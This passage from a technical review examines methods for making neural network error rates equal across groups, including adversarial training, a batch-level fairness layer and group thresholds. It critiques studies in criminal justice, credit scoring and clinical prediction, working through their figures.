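The label matters because it can help predict the group even when separation holds. In the worked example, 100 of the 150 positives are in group A, so an adversary given only a positive label should assign group A a probability of 0.67. Before any correction, a positive prediction raises this to 80/110, or 0.73, and a negative prediction lowers it to 0.50. Under separation it would stay at 0.67 either way. If the best possible adversary predicts the group no better from the score and label together than from the label alone, the score is independent of the group given the label. Separation then holds at every threshold, which is more than the constraints in earlier sections require.

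Adversarial training may not reach separation, because it can't find the best possible adversary and both networks keep changing. If the adversary predicts group A from high scores, the first network can increase the adversary's loss by giving group B higher scores than group A, which reverses the disparity instead of removing it. The adversary then learns the new pattern, and the cycle can repeat.

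Multipliers can oscillate too, but they respond to a gap we can measure directly, whereas an adversary's signal depends on how well it has been trained. If the adversary is too weak, it can miss the first network's violations of separation. If α is too large, the first network may give everyone the same score, which defeats any adversary. An over-parameterised network can also fit every training label, and its predictions then give the adversary almost no information beyond the labels themselves.

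Delaney and colleagues included an adversarial method in their CelebA experiments. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women on test data, in percentage points, averaged over the attributes in each row. The group thresholds used each person's inferred sex.

| Attributes predicted | Ordinary network | Adversarial training | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to gender | 16.5 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
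| Related to gender | 26.4 | 25.0 | 3.9 |
| Inconsistently labelled | 21.9 | 29.1 | 2.4 |

Adversarial training widened the gap in two of the three data sets and barely narrowed it in the other. On the last two sets, thresholds lowered accuracy by about one point compared with the ordinary network, and adversarial training lowered it by about half a point. Adversarial methods are typically meant to remove information about the group from a network's learned features, which is closer to demographic parity than to separation. The results therefore reflect poorly on adversarial training in general, but they do not directly test the version that uses the true label.

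### The fairness layer

The fairness layer of Troxell and colleagues (May 2026) corrects outputs within the network itself. It moves each batch of outputs to the closest set whose group averages are within a limit.

Suppose a batch has two people in each group, with outputs of 2 and 0 in group A and −1 and −1 in group B. The averages differ by 2. If the limit on this difference is 0 and the layer measures closeness by squared distance, it lowers both outputs in group A by 1 and raises both in group B by 1. In this simple case the layer is equivalent to group thresholds, since it shifts everyone in a group by the same amount. It therefore needs each person's group at prediction time.

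For separation, the layer would compare average outputs between groups among people with the same true label. Matching these averages is a weaker condition than equal error rates, and it requires true labels, which are unavailable for new people. The experiments limit differences in average output or average residual (the difference between the prediction and the true value) without conditioning on the label, so none of them imposes this constraint.

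The guarantee also doesn't apply to single predictions. A person's output depends on who else is in the batch, and a batch of one has no gap to limit. If every batch has the same group proportions, a model that meets the limit in each batch also meets it overall. Otherwise, the bound on the overall gap is looser. For example, if the groups are equally large overall, the averages never exceed 1 in absolute value, and one group's share of a batch can differ from one half by up to 0.05, the bound rises by 0.2, which is far more than a typical tolerance.

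For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict limit with a multiplier that they keep updating while the model is in use. Individual batches may then violate the limit, but the average of their gaps, weighted by batch size, is at most ε in the long run. The theorem does not bound this average after any particular number of predictions.

The main image experiments used five network designs to predict whether someone was smiling in CelebA and whether someone was over 30 in FairFace, another set of face photographs. All the methods in the table met the limits on average outputs.

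| Method | Accuracy, CelebA | Accuracy, FairFace |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness layer | 81.4% to 91.8% | 67.3% to 80.8% |
| Ordinary training, then the same projection | 80.9% to 89.3% | 67.0% to 76.5% |
| Penalty | 50.0% to 50.1% | 55.0% to 55.1% |

Training through the layer was better than adding the projection afterwards for every design, by 0.3 to 4.3 points. This comparison is the most useful because it isolates the benefit of letting the network adapt. The penalty results are less informative because meeting the strict tolerances of 0.001 and 0.0001 took penalty weights so large that the networks were hardly better than guessing. The comparison also lacks a multiplier method, and without an unconstrained network it doesn't show how much the constraint itself reduces accuracy.

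The layer had the lowest test loss on 22 to 27 of 32 synthetic regression datasets, depending on the batch sizes. With large batches, it did worse on six to eight datasets where the allowed range of predictions was narrow. Troxell and colleagues suggest that the narrow range made training harder.

### Choosing between the options

| Method | Group needed for each prediction? | Accuracy | Added cost | Strength of guarantee |
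|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | yes | at least as good as other methods on tabular data | seconds | equal error rates on the data used to set them, apart from sampling error on new people |
| Thresholds on inferred groups | no | about one point lost on two CelebA sets | a second output and a threshold search | a measured gap on validation data |
| *FRAPPE* | no | close to penalised training | training a correction | none for a chosen tolerance |
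| Adversarial training | no | slightly below ordinary training on CelebA | training a second network | none unless the adversary is nearly perfect |
| Fairness layer | yes, and the true label for separation | better than projection afterwards on images | an optimisation problem for each batch | average outputs over batches, not error rates |
| Multipliers with a mixture of saved models | no | depends on the surrogate and the choice of models | little per run, but models to store | average error rates on the training data |

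Group thresholds are the best starting point when group membership is known and the law allows decisions to use it. In some settings, disparate treatment rules prohibit this. The case for constrained training is stronger when the finished model can't use group membership, or when ordinary training produces scores that have lost useful information.

The two approaches can also be combined. Woodworth and colleagues propose training under an approximate constraint on half of the data, then post-processing the resulting yes-or-no predictions on the other half. Unlike the bound after constrained training alone, the bound on the final gap doesn't grow with the complexity of the model class, which is a major advantage for a large network. Post-processing also adds little error if training has already removed most of the gap. Removing a remaining gap of 0.05 adds at most five percentage points to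 the error.

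## What do results in criminal justice, credit and medicine show?

Studies in criminal justice, credit and medicine show that training can narrow the gaps between groups in a network's error rates, but few impose separation as an explicit constraint. Most use a penalty or an adversary, and some constrain a different criterion. The drawbacks are clearest in medicine, where closing the gaps often makes risk estimates less accurate and the reduction in gaps doesn't reliably carry over to new hospitals.

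### A COMPAS constraint on predictions, not errors

Chamon and colleagues tested their constrained training algorithm on the COMPAS data by limiting how often a model could predict reoffending in each of four racial groups. For every group s, the constraint was

share of group s predicted to reoffend ≤ share of everyone predicted to reoffend + 0.01.

This is a one-sided version of demographic parity. The true label doesn't appear in it, so it isn't separation.

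Without the constraint, logistic regression had a test accuracy of 68.5% and predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-American defendants and 24.1% of Caucasian defendants. The constraint hardly changed accuracy. It raised the rate for Caucasian defendants to 39.8% and lowered the rate for African-American defendants to 1.5 points above the average, slightly over the limit.

We can estimate how close this comes to separation. The constrained model predicted reoffending for 38.9% of people. At an accuracy of about 68.5%, that implies an overall true positive rate of about 0.58 and a false positive rate of about 0.23. Under separation, every group would have these rates, and the share of African-American defendants predicted to reoffend would be about 2.3 points above the overall share, because a larger share of them have a recorded new offence. The constraint allows only 1 point, so it moves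 the model to separation and then slightly past it. The errors that Chamon and colleagues report are consistent with this estimate. The unconstrained model inflated the false negative rate for Caucasian defendants, while the constrained model inflated it for African-American defendants.

The constrained model also used race as an explicit input. Being African-American raised the estimated odds of reoffending by almost 30% in the unconstrained model and lowered them by 40% in the constrained one.

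### Does a network help with so few features?

Chamon and colleagues write that a single-layer network gave the same results as logistic regression, but they give no figures. If "single layer" means no hidden layer, the network is logistic regression, and the results had to match. They make the remark while describing the unconstrained model, so it is unclear whether they trained the network under the constraint. They used one random training sample, so it is also unclear how much the results vary between splits.

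There is little reason to expect a network to do better on these data. In the version that Zafar and colleagues used, three age brackets, two sexes, two races and two levels of charge make 24 combinations, and the only other feature is the number of prior offences. A network can learn that prior offences matter more in some combinations than in others, but logistic regression needs only a few added interaction terms to do the same.

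Earlier experiments show no clear advantage in accuracy either. Unconstrained logistic regression has scored between 66.8% and 68.5% on COMPAS, and small unconstrained networks between 65.6% and 68.9%. The studies prepared the data differently, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better. In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a constrained model from the family that includes logistic regression tied for the smallest equalised odds gap on COMPAS, and its accuracy was within 0.003 of the best in the comparison.

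Repeated splits would make such comparisons more reliable. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) averages its COMPAS results over 50 random seeds. It trains a three-layer network on 30% of the data, fits the post-processing on another 35% and tests on the rest. This division also avoids setting thresholds on cases the network has already fitted.

### Separation and profit in lending

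Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured how much several fairness methods cost a lender. They used seven datasets, each with between 1,000 and 307,511 loan applicants, and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. Repayment was the positive class. They trained on 60% of each dataset, with five-fold cross-validation, and tested on the rest.

Adversarial debiasing, the version of adversarial training designed for separation, was the method closest to a separation-constrained network. None of the methods trained a network with multipliers on its error rates. The table shows average changes relative to unconstrained models, so a negative change in the separation gap is an improvement.

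| Method | Profit | AUC | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | −13.9% | −0.2% | −3.0% |
| Penalty for demographic parity | −4.3% | +0.4% | −9.4% |
| Reweighting the training data | −23.0% | −3.2% | −61.2% |
| Changing uncertain decisions in favour of younger applicants | −30.7% | −8.6% | −74.6% |
| Equalised odds post-processing | −59.7% | −16.2% | +11.1% |

Adversarial training reduced profit a lot and almost didn't narrow the gap. Part of the lost profit may be due to the choice of model, because the unconstrained results average over logistic regression, neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding an adversary to a network.

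Post-processing looks much worse in the results of Kozodoi and colleagues than in those of Cruz and Hardt, who found that it matched or beat the alternatives. This may be partly because Kozodoi and colleagues compared a method that aims for exact separation with methods that only reduce the gap, a kind of comparison that Cruz and Hardt criticised.

The measure of separation is also faulty. Kozodoi and colleagues add the signed gaps in the true and false positive rates before taking the absolute value:

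separation gap = ½·|Δ_TPR + Δ_FPR|.

Suppose younger applicants have a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3, while older applicants have rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The model has higher error rates of both kinds for younger applicants, but the two gaps cancel, so the measure is 0.

Kozodoi and colleagues found a surprisingly high rank correlation of 0.95 between their measures of separation and demographic parity, and concluded that a lender can satisfy both approximately at once. Much of this correlation may come from how they defined the measures. If half of the applicants in each group repay, their formula for separation equals the difference in acceptance rates, which is their measure of demographic parity. Repayment rates in these datasets are higher than one half, so the two measures are not identical.

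They also estimated how much profit would be lost by narrowing the gap, using the models with the best combinations of profit and fairness. Reducing the gap to below 0.2 lowered profit by 4.9% on average, while eliminating it lowered profit by more than 35%. The pattern is plausible, but a limit of 0.2 is loose, and choosing the best models by their test results makes the trade-off look better than a lender could expect.

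The profit figures depend on assumptions too. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that a repaid loan earns 26.6% of its value and that a default costs 27.5% on average. As printed, their formula also subtracts the interest lost on good applicants whom the lender rejects. Under this formula, a lender that rejects everyone makes a loss, although the paper describes this case as the baseline. Moving the baseline changes every percentage in the profit column.

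### People with no recorded outcome

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it approves the loan. Measured error rates therefore describe the people an earlier rule approved and can be wrong for applicants as a whole.

Suppose each group has 200 applicants who would repay. The lender previously approved 180 of them in group A and 100 in group B. A new model resembles the old rule, so it accepts 90% of these applicants who were approved before and 40% of those who were rejected.

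| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before, accepted by the new model | 162 of 180 | 90 of 100 |
| Rejected before, accepted by the new model | 8 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| Measured TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True TPR | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The lender sees only the first row and finds no gap, but the true gap is 0.20. A separation constraint would therefore change nothing, and more data from approved applicants wouldn't reveal the problem. Liu and colleagues found that training only on accepted applicants can lead a model to overestimate the creditworthiness of some groups. Kozodoi and colleagues cite this finding but don't correct for the problem in their own experiments. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject, but it would have to accept more defaults to get their repayment labels.

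Criminal justice has the same problem when a court detains someone before trial. They can't commit a new offence in the community, so we don't know whether a prediction of reoffending would have been correct. If judges detain one group more readily, its released members are a more heavily selected sample. Unequal policing can distort the labels further. Chamon and colleagues suggest that the higher recorded reoffending rate among African-American defendants may come from how the data were collected.

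### Penalties on hospital records

Medical studies provide much more evidence about networks. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained feedforward networks on three databases, the largest with about 8 million patients. The networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. The study tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected attribute (race and ethnicity, sex or age).

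Pfohl and colleagues added penalties with ten different weights. Their equalised odds penalty compares each group's whole score distribution with that of all patients, separately for patients with and without the outcome, so it targets separation at every threshold.

With few exceptions, a heavier penalty for equalised odds or equal opportunity reduced performance in every group. The networks generally became less well calibrated too. Part of the loss in calibration is unavoidable, because separation and calibration conflict when base rates differ. In the Stanford hospital data, about 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. Suppose a score is three times as common among patients who die as among survivors. Separation at every threshold requires this ratio to be the same in both age groups. The score then corresponds to a 2% risk of death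 for the younger patients and an 11% risk for the older ones, so it can't be an accurate probability for both.

Some penalties failed to reduce the violation they targeted. For readmission, the heaviest penalty for violating equal opportunity between the sexes raised the measured violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069. This measure adds up how far each group's predicted probabilities would have to move, on average, to match the overall distribution. The starting value was tiny, so there was little to correct. The penalty also compared logarithms of the probabilities, while the evaluation compared the probabilities, so reducing the penalty term didn't necessarily reduce the measured violation.

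Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-offs compared with true constraints. They mention the proxy-Lagrangian method as an alternative but didn't test it, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy a network would lose if the multipliers responded to error rates at a single threshold.

Even large hospital databases contain few cases from some groups. The Stanford data cover 198,644 patients, including 7,813 Black patients, of whom 5.8% were readmitted. The test set contained a tenth of the data, so it included roughly 45 readmitted Black patients. For this group, a true positive rate near one half would have a standard error of about 0.07. Pfohl and colleagues trained ten versions of each network on these data but tested all ten on the same patients, so the reported standard deviations don't include the error from having so few patients in the test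 set.

*Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) comes closer to an explicit constraint. It retrains a model, first trained for performance, with a separate equalised odds tolerance for each protected attribute. But the algorithm checks those tolerances on the training samples, so an over-parameterised network could satisfy them by fitting every label.

### What miscalibration does to treatment decisions

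Calibration matters in medicine because doctors often treat patients whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied estimates of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. US guidelines use thresholds of 7.5% and 20% in decisions about statins, which lower cholesterol.

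They judged models by net benefit, which weighs the good that treatment does against its harm. In its simplest form, with threshold t,

net benefit = true positives/N − (t/(1 − t)) · false positives/N.

At a threshold of 7.5%, the weight on false positives is 0.081, so finding one patient who needs treatment counts as much as avoiding about 12 unnecessary treatments. The experiments used a related formula that assumes statins reduce risk by 27.5%.

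As the weight of the equalised odds penalty increased, the differences in true and false positive rates between racial and ethnic groups shrank towards zero, but AUC fell in every group. A small penalty slightly improved calibration, because the unconstrained network had overestimated risk, and it had little effect on net benefit.

Large penalties reduced net benefit in every group. They moved the network's estimates towards the average risk, which made them too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk patients. For example, if the average risk were 8% and the network gave almost everyone an estimate close to that, a patient with a true risk of 3% would receive statins unnecessarily at the 7.5% threshold. At the 20% threshold, a patient with a true risk of 25% would wrongly go without them.

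Most of this loss came from miscalibration, not from the lower AUC, so Pfohl and colleagues could recover much of it by adjusting the threshold for each group. But using different thresholds can reopen the gaps that the penalty closed. Even after the adjustment, no penalty weight gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

This is strong evidence against large equalised odds penalties for this decision, but it assumes that label errors don't differ between groups. The labels came from insurance claims, so if strokes in one group are less likely to lead to a recorded diagnosis, a model can appear calibrated for that group while underestimating its risk. The analysis also assumes that every patient above the threshold can be treated.

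*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes that, when treatment is scarce, each group's net benefit should be compared before and after a model comes into use, and the lowest one raised. Scarcity forces the treatment threshold above the clinically best value, but a health service could raise it less for the worst-served group. Making another group worse off does not help meet this goal, though it can help satisfy separation.

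### COVID-19 screening at four hospital groups

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify COVID-19 in emergency departments from blood tests and vital signs. They used the same version of adversarial training as the credit study, with ethnicity as the protected attribute.

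Yang and colleagues trained the network on 701 confirmed cases and 114,957 negative cases from Oxford's hospitals. They took the negative cases from before the pandemic to avoid mislabelling infected people who had never been tested. They then evaluated the network on later patients in Oxford and on patients at three other hospital groups. The table shows the standard deviation of each rate across ethnic groups, which is 0 under separation.

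| Hospital group | Patients (with COVID-19) | TPR, ordinary → adversarial | FPR, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, later patients | 22,857 (2,012) | 0.039 → 0.022 | 0.057 → 0.054 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 (2,005) | 0.049 → 0.048 | 0.036 → 0.036 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 (439) | 0.099 → 0.098 | 0.051 → 0.039 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 (144) | 0.096 → 0.095 | 0.104 → 0.097 |

Adversarial training reduced AUC only slightly, by at most 0.010, but it is less certain that it made true positive rates more equal across ethnic groups. Outside Oxford, the variation in these rates hardly changed. The larger improvement in Oxford could be due to chance, because the smaller ethnic groups had so few cases. At the overall infection rate, the Oxford test data would contain about 25 infected Black patients and 14 infected patients of mixed ethnicity. If the network had the same true positive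 rate of 0.85 for every group, sampling error alone would typically produce a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the groups' measured rates, which is more than either figure in the Oxford row.

The numbers were smaller still in Bedfordshire, where perhaps four of the 36 Black patients had COVID-19, so detecting one more would raise the measured true positive rate by 25 percentage points. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) criticises equalised odds for ignoring the size of groups and the rarity of outcomes, and compares overall error rates instead. Overall error rates give more stable estimates but can hide missed cases. If 2% of patients in each group die, a model that predicts survival for everyone has a 2% error rate in each group but detects no deaths.

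Differences between hospitals were larger than the effect of the adversary. Yang and colleagues set the threshold to detect 90% of cases, but on the test data the networks detected 84% to 87%. The false positive rate was about 18% in Bedfordshire and between 33% and 37% in Portsmouth. Yang and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold at each site, but this would require local patients with known labels.

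They also trained a network on data from all four hospital groups and used the adversary to reduce differences between hospitals. The standard deviation of the false positive rate fell from 0.053 to 0.048, and AUC from 0.905 to 0.902. The same group used reinforcement learning to address differences between ethnic groups and between hospitals in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023).

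### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of transfer between hospitals. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 image networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five other methods. The networks identified X-rays showing an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or no abnormality. The team then tested them on X-rays from five other datasets.

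The fairness measure was the gap between groups in one error rate, chosen to capture missed illness, so it corresponds to equal opportunity. On new images from the Boston data, ordinary networks had large gaps. For an enlarged heart, the false negative rate differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods that reweighted the groups, or removed information about the group from the network's features, closed this gap with a similar AUC.

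Calibration worsened in some tasks. Among networks for detecting the absence of any abnormality, those with smaller error-rate gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race.

A small gap in Boston also did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and protected attribute. It was negative in five and weakly positive in three. For fluid around the lungs and age, it was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston remained the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50.

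A gap between groups can appear when a model is used at a new hospital. A network trained on the CheXpert X-rays from Stanford wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy at nearly the same rate, so a constraint on that data would have had almost nothing to correct. On images from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which created a gap of about 3 points.

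Yang and colleagues found smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals when they chose the network whose features revealed the least about the protected attribute than when they chose the one with the smallest gap in Boston. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for this difference, but a rank test on their 42 settings couldn't produce a value that small. They probably treated 1,000 resampled averages as independent observations. This way of choosing a model is promising, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the p-value implies.

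### Retrospective tests and deployment

All of these studies tested models retrospectively, on stored records with known outcomes. None documents a separation-constrained network in routine use. The "prospective validation" in the COVID-19 study used records of patients who arrived after the training period. This is a better test than a random split, but it doesn't show what doctors would have done with the predictions or whether patients would have benefited.

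Regulation doesn't necessarily fill this gap. In 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration didn't require external validation of clinical AI models and relied on the developer's own assessment. They recommended continuously monitoring each group's results after deployment.

Monitoring separation after deployment is harder than measuring it on old records, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model correctly identifies 100 patients who would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment, and statins reduce their risk by 27.5%. About 27 of them avoid the event and appear in the records as false positives. If one group has better access to treatment, its measured false positive rate will rise more, even if the model was equally accurate for both groups. A constraint based on those records would penalise the model for a difference caused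 by treatment.
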